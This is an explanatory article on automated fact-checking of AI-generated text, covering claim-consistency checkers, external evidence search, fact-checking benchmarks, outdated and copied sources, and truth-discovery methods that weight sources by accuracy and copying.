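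Checkers with similar overall scores can make different errors. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its decision models, used alone, accepted 89.1% and caught 66.6%. That model's balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was less than two points lower, but it missed about a third of the unsupported claims, compared with less than a quarter for GauntletScore.

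*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found a similar difference between Jev and GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI. Its scores come from a sample of 495 claims, so they aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
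| Jev, with doubtful claims sent to GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The differences in balanced accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The combined arrangement saved money mainly because it used the expensive model less often. Choosing a similar share of claims at random to send to GPT-6 Astra worked about as well as choosing them by Jev's confidence.

Checkers can also do worse on specialized subjects. According to *FISCAL* (2025), MiniCheck-7B correctly judged 69.2% of claims in one financial dataset and 58.6% in another. Training it on financial examples raised these figures to 75.6% and 62.6%.

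### Errors that a source can expose

Min and colleagues examined 30 statements by PerplexityAI that human annotators had marked as unsupported. These statements include most of the kinds of error a consistency check is meant to find.

| Error | Generated text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | Julia Faye's films include *Cleopatra* (1934) | Neither page mentions the other |
| Confused people | William Waldegrave's grandfather was James II | James II was the grandfather of James Waldegrave, an 18th-century earl |
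| Wrong date | Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023 | He became one in November 2020 |
| Distorted paraphrase | Eric Hacker was the league's Pitcher of the Year | He was its Pitcher of the Week |

Automatic checkers catch all these kinds of error, but not reliably. In one set of summaries of full-length news articles, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while the decision model alone caught 21. Most of the additional errors GauntletScore caught were in details, such as two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, or a writer the article never names. It often caught them by reading the summary one sentence at a time, which helps because one wrong detail is easy to miss in a summary that is otherwise right. Hobbs and Hinson used AI agents to classify these errors, and no person checked the classification.

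A number can differ from the source for innocent reasons, such as rounding, so wrong numbers are harder to catch than they look. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. This rule decided the verdict on 136 claims, 107 of which it rejected even though people had labelled them as supported.

Checkers can also wrongly reject accurate paraphrases. In a sample of GauntletScore's errors on claims from Wikipedia, the system often rejected a fair rewording or objected to a trivial missing detail.

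Invented details can be hard to find because nothing in the source corresponds to them. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) tested this with texts based on lists of facts. In the paper's example, the list gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw but the text gives Krakow, which is an incorrect fact. The text also mentions her husband, who is not in the list, which counts as an extra fact.

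When prompted to do the task, GPT-5.1 scored 78.1 out of 100 at identifying incorrect facts but only 18.0 at identifying extra ones. The low score may partly reflect wording, since the scoring compared the model's own phrasing of each extra fact with a reference. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained for the task scored 97.1 on incorrect facts and 81.3 on extra ones. The same procedure created the errors in its training and test examples, so it might do less well on errors that arise naturally.

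### Google's AI Overviews

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked the summaries that Google places above its search results against the pages they cite. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of these produced a summary. They used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to split each summary into claims and compare each claim with the text of all the cited pages.

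| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (a source gives this time for 2025) |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one source gives 2023, another 2024) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source describes a loop around it without entering orbit) |
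| Not mentioned | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival (no source mentions AXS) |

Xu and colleagues counted the last three groups as unsupported. Before rounding, they make up 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine.

The verdicts seem reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of them, 20 from each group, and disagreed with only two, neither of which was in the unsupported groups. Missing evidence is a bigger problem, because the program did not read social media or video pages. Of the unsupported claims, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also changed between Google's answer and the check.

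The count may leave out other errors, because the program could check only the claims it extracted. In 100 overviews that people examined, the splitting step missed 273 facts, about one in six.

A second study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker support. The researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements whose citations they could check, plus or minus about 12 percentage points.

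The subject alone can't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in their health category. However, that category contained only 74 overviews and came from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used long, often complicated questions and a different checking model. Agnoli and colleagues also checked statements against the citations attached to them, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. The 11% figure therefore applies to one set of searches under a fairly generous rule and is not a fixed error rate for AI Overviews.

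### Copied errors and true corrections

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the health overviews against criteria that physicians had written. Overviews with better-supported statements were not more accurate or complete (the correlation was 0.01), and those without any citations scored about as well as the rest. On shorter questions there was a correlation of only 0.06.

One explanation they suggest is that Google's model wrote largely from parametric knowledge and the citations had little to do with the answer. Another is that some cited pages were out of date or disagreed with medical consensus. A consistency check would not reveal the second problem, because a statement copied from an outdated page is fully supported by that page.

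If the correct date for Alder College is 1836 but the only source gives 1838, a perfect checker will accept 1838 and reject 1836. A weaker checker might let 1836 through by mistake, so improving the checker would make it more likely to reject the correct date.

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the task as deciding whether a given context logically supports a statement. A claim that is true but does not follow from the document counts as unsupported, according to Do Rosario and Atef. This rule is sensible for finding what a model added, but a score of 79.5% on the benchmark does not measure how often a checker recognizes false statements in its sources.

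FActScore has the same limit. Min and colleagues chose to measure whether a source that users "consider to be trustworthy and reliable" supports a text's claims, rather than whether the claims are true. If the source is the Alder corpus, a text that repeats the alumnus's mistake can still score 100%.

Their definition also rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. The Alder corpus violates the last assumption because its sentences give two different years and some are copies.

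Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit the assumptions reasonably well, but even Wikipedia had exceptions. PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various debutant director awards". The same words appeared on Wikipedia, but a table there correctly listed only one award. The annotators marked the claim as unsupported, but they would have had no reason to doubt it if they had seen only the sentence that PerplexityAI copied.

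### When any passage will do

MiniCheck accepts a claim if at least one document supports it. If $M(D_j, c)$ is the checker's score for claim $c$ against document $D_j$, the claim's overall score is the highest of them:

$$\text{support}(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c)$$

This any-passage rule makes sense when the documents agree. Most passages in a corpus are unrelated to any given claim, so requiring all of them to support it would reject almost every claim. The table shows the rule applied to the five Alder sentences, using invented scores and treating each sentence as a separate document.

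| Source sentence | "Alder was founded in 1838" | "Alder was founded in 1836" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "…probably founded in 1838…" | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 2. "…dates from 1838" | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 3. "Alder College was founded in 1838" | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 4. "…signed its charter in May 1836" | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 5. "…first students in October 1836…" | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Highest score | **0.99** | **0.81** |

Both claims pass, so a text that gave 1838 in one paragraph and 1836 in another would get a perfect score. The scores of 0.99 and 0.81 differ only because sentence 3 has nearly the same wording as the claim, while sentence 4 requires the checker to treat signing a charter as founding a college.

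The rule also becomes more lenient as the corpus grows. Suppose a checker has a 2% chance of mistakenly finding support for a false claim in any one passage. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 10% with five passages and 64% with 50. In a contaminated corpus, checking more passages also makes it more likely that one of them actually contains the falsehood.

Looking for contradiction as well as support gives four possible verdicts:

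| | No passage contradicts the claim | At least one passage contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one passage supports the claim** | Supported | Disputed |
| **No passage supports it** | Not mentioned | Contradicted |

Both Alder dates are now disputed, as is the claim about *Kick*, which a sentence supported and a table contradicted. Tang and colleagues didn't include a separate label for contradiction because it was rare in their benchmark, so MiniCheck gives the same verdict on a claim that the source contradicts and one that it never mentions.

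Xu and colleagues labeled 1,367 claims in AI Overviews as having conflicting sources. If they had counted those claims as supported because at least one passage supported them, the unsupported share would have been 9.6% instead of 11.0%.

Checking for contradiction takes more work than checking for support, because the checker has to read every relevant passage instead of stopping at the first one that supports the claim. It can also report conflicts that don't exist, for instance between the date of a college's charter and the date of its first classes.

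GauntletScore reduces false alarms by counting a contradiction only if two of its models agree. It accepted more supported claims than its strictest model alone did on the same sample (82.5% against 79.7%), but caught fewer unsupported ones (77.5% against 79.5%).

Even a flawless contradiction check would give 1836 and 1838 the same verdict. Choosing between them takes information about where each sentence came from.

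### True claims that mislead together

A text can also mislead when its sources are accurate and support every claim in it, for example when two people have the same name. The RAMDocs dataset includes two Michael Jordans, a basketball player born in 1963 and a professor born in 1956. A system that merges them could write "Michael Jordan was a basketball player. He was born in 1956."

A checker replaces "He" with the name and gets two claims. The page about the player supports the first and the page about the professor supports the second, so the text gets a FActScore of 100% even though the player and the professor are different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) identifies this problem in FActScore and in citation recall, a similar measure of whether cited sources support a text.

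D-FActScore groups the facts in a paragraph and checks the whole group against information about one person, choosing the person who fits best. If a paragraph confuses two people named Jordan and makes one claim that is true of each, only one claim fits either person, so the score falls to 50%. The method assumes that the paragraph is about a single person, so a paragraph that correctly compared the two Jordans would lose points too.

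Splitting a sentence into parts can make a checker miss this kind of error. If the system had written "Michael Jordan, a basketball player, was born in 1956", a checker that compared the whole sentence with one document at a time should have rejected it, because neither page supports both parts. A checker that splits the sentence finds support for each part on a different page.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also remove the words that connect two facts. Suppose Alder College dismissed its president in May and auditors discovered missing money in September. The sentence "Alder dismissed its president after auditors discovered missing money" is false, but a careless split produces two true claims, that Alder dismissed its president and that auditors discovered missing money. D-FActScore would not catch this error, because both claims are about the same college.

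A checker that read that whole sentence would catch the word "after". But a system could also write, "Auditors discovered missing money at Alder. The college dismissed its president." Both sentences are true, and neither gives the order of events or a cause. To catch the false impression, a checker would have to work out what a reader is likely to conclude from the two sentences together and compare that with the sources.

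## What can a checker catch by searching for outside evidence?

An external check compares each claim with evidence from outside the source corpus. If Alder College's charter is online and the search finds it, the check might reject 1838 even if every document in the corpus gives that year.

### FEVER and the basic design

Most external checkers still follow the design of *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that people made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

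Twenty-three teams competed to do the same automatically, as Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*. Most of their programs selected Wikipedia pages, picked out relevant sentences, and then used an NLI model to compare those sentences with the claim. One claim was that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. To confirm it, a program needed one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that identifies that county as the most populous in the country.

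A system earned a point for labeling a claim correctly, but if the label was "supported" or "refuted", it also had to return a complete set of evidence sentences. The best system labeled 68.2% of claims correctly and scored 64.2% under the evidence requirement. A system that always answered "not enough information" would have scored 33.3%, because the three labels were equally common and that label required no evidence.

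Checking claims in FEVER is much easier than checking them on the open web. FEVER treats Wikipedia as true, and most of its false claims are small alterations of a Wikipedia sentence, so a contradicting sentence usually exists. But a lack of evidence sometimes meant only that nobody had found it. After the competition, volunteers reviewed the evidence that systems had returned for 618 claims and concluded that 87 claims labeled "not enough information" should have been "supported" or "refuted". The volunteers concentrated on claims that many systems had got wrong, so such errors were probably less common in the whole collection.

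### Checking a long text

Like a consistency check, an external check of a long text starts by splitting it into claims. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) then rewrites vague references such as pronouns, discards claims it labels irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google Search.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracts statements nobody needs to check or could check, such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". Their checker, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that someone could verify, and uses the neighbouring sentences to make each claim understandable alone. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. However, Song and colleagues had told the raters to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, and they left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money.

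The checker next writes a search query. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query. This is risky when the claim contains a false date, because a search for "Alder College was founded in 1838" will tend to favour pages that contain 1838. "When was Alder College founded?" is a more neutral query.

Searching with good questions can also find more evidence. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of searching on the same 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 of them, searching with questions written by a model found it for 9, and searching with questions written by people found it for 16.

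Retrieval is often the weakest step. In *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) examined 30 wrong verdicts from their checker, which used GPT-3.5, and traced 16 to retrieval, 8 to badly extracted claims and 6 to misjudged evidence. For example, the checker retrieved a passage about unflavoured black tea for a claim about Java tea as a diuretic. A newer model would probably misjudge less evidence, but it would still fail if a website blocked it or the search missed the right page.

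The checker then judges the claim against the evidence it has found. VeriScore retrieves up to ten search results, each with a title, a short extract and a link. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from model-written texts to see what verdicts such results can support.

| What the search results showed | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They supported every part of the claim | 176 | 55% |
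| They contradicted part of it | 9 | 2.8% |
| They left part of it open | 128 | 40% |
| They disagreed about part of it | 7 | 2.2% |

VeriScore combines the last three groups into one verdict, "unsupported". Only 9 of these 144 claims conflicted with the search results and had no support from them. An editor who deleted every unsupported claim would mostly delete claims that the search had not settled, some of them true.

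Finally, the checker combines its verdicts into a score for the whole text. VeriScore takes into account both how many claims have support and how much the text covers. If a text has $C$ claims, of which $S$ have support, and $K$ is the median number of claims in comparable texts, the score is:

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose 8 of a text's 10 claims have support and comparable texts have a median of 16. Then *P* is 0.8, *R* is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. Including *R* prevents a model from getting a perfect score with one safe sentence. The score is useful for comparing models, but an editor needs the verdicts on individual claims.

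### AVeriTeC and real-world claims

The AVeriTeC collection, first released in 2023, pairs web evidence with claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. It adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking". One claim with this label is that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but rose in 2018. A checker that looked only for a supporting page would accept the claim and miss the selective framing.

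As in FEVER, a correct verdict counts only if the system also returns adequate evidence. The organizers measure adequacy by comparing the system's evidence with a reference set from human annotators, so a correct verdict with good evidence can still score nothing if the annotators did not use that evidence.

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, and Akhtar and colleagues describe the second. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which used claims that combine text and images.

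| Competition | Best score | Evidence needed for a point |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, 2018 | 64.2% | One complete set of Wikipedia sentences |
| AVeriTeC, 2024 | 63% | Enough wording in common with the reference evidence |
| AVeriTeC, 2025 | 33.2% | More than half of the facts in the reference evidence |
| AVerImaTeC, 2026 | 54.5% | At least 30% of the reference evidence |

The competition changed each year, so these scores don't show that checkers got worse in 2025 and then recovered. The 2025 competition had new claims and a different evidence test. It also allowed only open models that could run on one graphics processor and averaged no more than a minute per claim. In 2026, the winning team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model, and the organizers set a lower threshold for evidence.

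The evidence tests are also imprecise. Their automatic scores had a correlation of about 0.4 in 2025 and 0.3 in 2026 with people's ratings of how well the systems' evidence covered the reference evidence.

Checkers did worst when the evidence did not clearly show whether a claim was true or false. The 2025 winner scored 40% on refuted claims, 10% on claims with too little evidence, and 6% on claims with conflicting evidence. The 2026 winner scored 57% on refuted claims and zero on claims with too little evidence, though there were only about 20 of those.

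A checker that rarely reports having too little evidence will issue unfounded verdicts. In a small part of the 2025 evaluation, people read the evidence that systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. When people judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had given the same verdict in only 24% of cases and had usually labeled the claim true or false in the rest.

The competitions also made searching easier than it is on the open web. In 2025, the organizers supplied about 1,000 web addresses for each claim, including the annotators' own sources and the results of searches based on the reference questions and answers. This process found complete evidence for 19 of the 20 claims in the comparison of queries, but a checker has no reference answers to search with for a new claim.

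### Chatbots and PolitiFact

Much larger tests have used PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization that rates political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate 6,137 of these claims. One claim was that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on land owned by Bill Gates.

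They measured performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each of the six labels, it combines the share of claims with that label that a model finds and how often the model is right when it uses that label, then averages the six results. Standard models without search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, and models trained to reason before answering did little better. Confusing "Half true" with "Mostly true" counts as an error, so these low scores don't mean that the models labeled most false claims as true.

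DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from web search moderate, but the results differed sharply between companies' models. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, while two Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in only 14 of its answers, so it may have made little use of the search results.

The best results came from a curated database of PolitiFact article summaries. When the prompt included the most relevant ones, every model improved, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

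Each summary in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six for 98% of claims. A model could therefore usually succeed by finding the matching summary and copying its label, so the experiment can't establish their conclusion that models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by reasoning. Copying may also explain much of the gain from web search, since GPT-4o with search cited the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

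Looking up existing fact-checks is still worthwhile, especially for viral political claims. It won't help with the founding date of an obscure college, which no fact-checker is likely to have investigated. The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may search and reason considerably better.

### A search before writing

An external check can also run before a system writes anything. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* with Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model. They asked it to write articles about false claims, such as the claim that an HPV vaccine developed in Nigeria causes infertility.

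The model first turned the request into a search query. The program retrieved up to five pages, excluding sites on a list of unreliable sources, and the model classified the requested topic as factual or non-factual. A "non-factual" verdict was meant to prevent the article from being written. Khan and colleagues tried 440 requests based on false claims and 400 based on true ones, each in eight languages.

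The gate reduced the number of false articles in every language, by up to 53%, but it also blocked many true ones. Without the gate, the model wrote nearly all of the articles based on true claims.

Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States, particularly in English, Arabic and French. It was often better when the language matched the region, as with Nepali for claims about Nepal. Accuracy remained low in Igbo, a Nigerian language with relatively little material online. The gate could therefore handle a claim correctly in one language and fail on the same claim in another.

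Khan and colleagues attribute the blocked articles to incomplete evidence and excessive scepticism. Their prompt probably contributed. They instructed the model to answer "factual" if the pages supported the topic and "non-factual" if they contradicted it, but gave no option for pages that did neither. In the study by Song and colleagues, search results did not settle 40% of claims, so a gate with only these two answers must often classify claims without enough evidence.

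External checks work best on falsehoods that reliable pages already contradict. For example, fact-checkers could refute the claim that nobody had ever asked Ron DeSantis about the coronavirus by citing the transcript of an interview in which someone did.

### Claims that nobody has refuted yet

Often no page contradicts a new falsehood. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, discuss the claim that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before fact-checkers investigated it, no one would have had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption about the vaccines' ingredients.

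To find out how common this is, Glockner and colleagues analysed how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims.

| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence that directly contradicts it | 20 |
| Evidence against the reasoning or source behind it | 35 |
| Proof that it came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| A lack of trusted evidence for it | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

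By this count, a checker that looks only for a contradicting page could refute 27% of the claims. In most other cases, it would need to know where the claim came from. For example, no comparable statistics existed to contradict a claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco were illiterate, but fact-checkers found that it relied on a ten-year-old document.

When fact-checkers publish an article about a new false claim, they create counter-evidence that was missing before. Full Fact saw some chatbots give corrected answers after its articles appeared. A fair test of how a checker handles new misinformation must therefore exclude fact-checking articles and anything published after the claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), for example, removes more than 150 fact-checking sites from its evidence and restricts searches to pages published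 before the claim.

The 2026 competition with images applied both restrictions to the evidence it supplied. The winner still scored 57% on refuted claims, about twice what one might expect from the count by Glockner and colleagues. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Glockner and colleagues excluded claims that depend on analysing an image. A photograph with a false caption often has an earlier original that contradicts the caption. Fact-checkers had used reverse image search for two-thirds of the competition's test claims.

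Memory could also have helped the winner, since 330 of the 352 claims dated from before Gemini 2.5 Pro's training cut-off. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the winner also scored on 16 of the 22 newer claims. But that sample is small, and the supplied evidence included pages that human annotators had already found useful.

Lu and Setiawan (2026) tested the effect of later evidence more directly in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, 2,513 AVeriTeC claims that were either true or false. In one condition, the model received only evidence that the researchers could date to before the claim. In the other, it could also receive later and undated evidence.

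| Claims | Accuracy with earlier evidence only | Accuracy without a date limit |
|---|---|---|
| No datable earlier evidence (1,361) | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Some datable earlier evidence (1,152) | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All claims (2,513) | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Lu and Setiawan found no datable earlier evidence for 54% of the claims. This supports the argument by Glockner and colleagues, but the figure overstates how often such evidence is missing, because Lu and Setiawan excluded the many web pages with no clear publication date, some of which might have been old enough.

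Accuracy without earlier evidence is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of the claims were false and a checker that rejected everything would have scored close to 68%. The model could also have memorized how events turned out. When Lu and Setiawan tested it without any evidence, it labeled 42% of true claims as true, but only 13% when they replaced names and dates with placeholders. For example, it accepted with certainty the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, but rejected the same sentence with the details hidden.

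Hiding details can make any claim harder to judge, which could explain why Qwen3-14B did worse without them. But GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training data ended in 2017, did not do worse, which suggests that Qwen3-14B had relied on its memory of later events. That kind of memory can't help with falsehoods invented after a model was trained.

Glockner and colleagues were therefore right that tests with later evidence make checkers look better than they are. The newer results don't support a fixed limit of 27%, because checkers can use indirect evidence and some kinds of claim are easier to refute than others. Claims like the one about Jepp Hansen, the non-existent Danish pilot, are still a serious problem, since there may be no relevant evidence until somebody investigates.

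### Pages that have gone out of date

Outside evidence can also be out of date. Suppose Alder had 2,100 students last year and has 2,400 this year. A checker that finds only last year's page will reject a text that correctly gives the new figure and accept one that gives the old figure as current.

Outdated information may be a more common problem than outright misinformation. In the search results that Cattan and colleagues studied, it caused conflicts about 12 times as often as false information did.

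What people know about a fact can change even when the fact doesn't. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook treated it as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it, but allowed such posts again in May 2021, as the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory gained serious attention. A checker that found only pages from 2020 might have called the claim false, even if later pages might have led it to leave the question open.

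Preferring the newest page would help if checkers could reliably tell how old a page was. Lu and Setiawan looked for dates in web addresses, page text and hidden page data, but found a trustworthy date for only 40% of 5,565 pieces of evidence. Of the dated evidence, 19% was newer than the claim, even though AVeriTeC's rules required evidence available before the claim. They did not check a sample of the dates by hand, so some may be wrong.

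Even a correct publication date may not apply to everything on the page. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes a search limited to pages from before November 2021. It returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. A checker that dismissed the database as nine years old would miss its recent entries. Another result was a 2016 article with a link in the margin to news from December 2023, so a checker that used the newest date on the page would date the article to 2023.

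### When the search finds the same mistake

The search may also return the falsehood already in the corpus, especially if the corpus came from the web, because the checker is then searching where the mistake spread. Du and colleagues found in 2022 that synthetic false documents sharply lowered checkers' accuracy. It is much less clear how often checkers encounter false pages that no researcher planted.

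Few studies come close to measuring how much misinformation search results contain. Song and colleagues found that search results disagreed about only 7 of 320 claims, but results can agree and still be wrong. If every result repeated the same falsehood, the claim would count as supported. Their annotators judged whether the results supported each claim, without separately establishing whether it was true.

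Khan and colleagues knew which claims were false, and their gate let some of the false ones through even after removing sites on the list of unreliable sources. But they did not separate cases where a page repeated the falsehood from those where the model misread an accurate page.

For some of the false narratives in NPR's audit, every relevant search link repeated the falsehood. But all the narratives were foreign propaganda, so the audit can't show how common the problem is for other subjects. Cattan and colleagues found few cases of misinformation. Together, the two studies suggest that false pages are rare in most searches but can dominate the results when someone is actively spreading a claim. Neither study covered obscure facts like Alder's founding date.

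The way a checker combines its evidence can make repetition more harmful. The tool by Boonsanong and colleagues gives every retrieved passage equal weight and calculates a credibility score:

$$\text{credibility} = \frac{\text{pieces of evidence that support the claim}}{\text{all pieces of evidence}}$$

The tool displays scores of 0.6 or more in green, for high credibility, and scores from 0.3 to just under 0.6 in orange. Suppose the five Alder sentences are on five separate web pages and the tool retrieves all of them. Three of the five pages support the false year, so it scores 0.6 and appears in green, while the true year scores 0.4 and appears in orange.

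The tool also lets readers exclude individual pages. If a reader removed the two pages that copied the alumnus, the score for 1838 would fall to 0.33 and the score for 1836 would rise to 0.67, which would reverse the colours. But a reader would have no reason, from the scores alone, to remove those pages instead of the ones with the charter and the diary.

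## How can a system choose between sources that disagree?

The simplest rule is to count the sources and pick the most common answer. It fails for Alder College, because two of the three sentences that give 1838 are copies.

False reports often spread by copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

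### When counting works

Counting works well if the sources are independent, because there are usually many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), give the exact condition. Suppose each source is wrong with probability ε, and there are *n* equally likely wrong answers. The most common answer is then the one most likely to be true as long as:

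$$\varepsilon < \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If each source is wrong 90% of the time but the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong dates, the correct date still gets the most votes on average, with 10% against 9% for each wrong date. Copying removes this advantage because sources then repeat the same wrong date.

### Estimating accuracy and truth together

A system could also give more weight to accurate sources, but measuring a source's accuracy requires knowing which facts are true, which is what the weights are meant to help decide.

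Truth discovery is a branch of database research that estimates both together. An early method is TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues introduced in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007). Dong and colleagues added a way to detect copying. Their method works in a loop, which *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) also describes:

1. Assume that all sources are equally accurate.
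2. Estimate how likely it is that each source copied from each of the others.
3. Score every answer by the accuracy of the sources that give it, with a discount for likely copies.
4. Estimate each source's accuracy again, as the average probability that its answers are true.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

The score of an answer *v* is a weighted vote:

$$C(v) = \sum_{S \text{ gives } v} I(S)\,\ln\frac{n\,A(S)}{1-A(S)}$$

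*A(S)* is the estimated accuracy of source *S*, and *I(S)* is the probability that *S* did not copy the answer from a source already counted.

To apply this to Alder, suppose sentences 2 and 3 come from college guides that are right 90% of the time. The archive with the charter is also right 90% of the time, while the alumnus and the farmer are each right 60% of the time. Suppose also that there are ten possible wrong years and that each copied sentence counts as a fifth of a vote.

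| Method | 1838 | 1836 |
|---|---|---|
| Count every sentence | 3 | 2 |
| Merge the copies | 1 | 2 |
| Weight by accuracy, ignoring copying | 11.7 | 7.2 |
| Weight by accuracy and discount the copies | 4.5 | 7.2 |

Weighting sources by accuracy alone makes the false date seem better supported, because two generally reliable guides copied it. Dong and colleagues found that in simulated data with many copiers, weighting by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than simply counting sources.

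They illustrate the full method with five sources that list the employers of five database researchers. Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, with a few changes, so a majority vote gets three researchers wrong. The hardest case is Carey, who worked at UCI. Only source 1 gives UCI, while sources 3, 4 and 5 give BEA.

| | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
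| Estimated accuracy of source 1 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Estimated accuracy of source 3 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Score for UCI (true) | 1.61 | 2.51 | 4.73 |
| Score for BEA (false) | 2.00 | 2.14 | 1.47 |

BEA leads at first. But discounting copied votes helps source 1's answers win for other researchers, which raises its estimated accuracy. By round 4, its vote is enough to make UCI the chosen answer, even though no other source supports it.

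Dong and colleagues also tested the method on real listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They compared the results with the covers of 100 books. Counting found the right authors for 71% of them, weighting by accuracy for 79%, discounting copies for 83%, and combining the last two for 87%.

According to *Data Fusion* (2015), a later comparison on two real data sets also favoured considering accuracy and copying together. But *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) reports obvious room for improvement in the existing methods. It also reports a surprising amount of inconsistency and many poor sources in two fields where the researchers had expected fairly clean data.

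### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Two sources may agree because both are right, so a shared mistake is the best evidence of copying. The table shows why, using the settings from the bookshop test. Each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the source it copies.

| What two sources share | Probability if they are independent | Probability if one copies the other |
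|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 64% | 77% |
| The same wrong answer | 0.04% | 16% |

Two sources are 400 times as likely to share a mistake if one copies the other as they are if they work independently. If the system starts with a 20% probability of copying, one shared mistake raises it to 99%, while one shared right answer raises it only to 23%.

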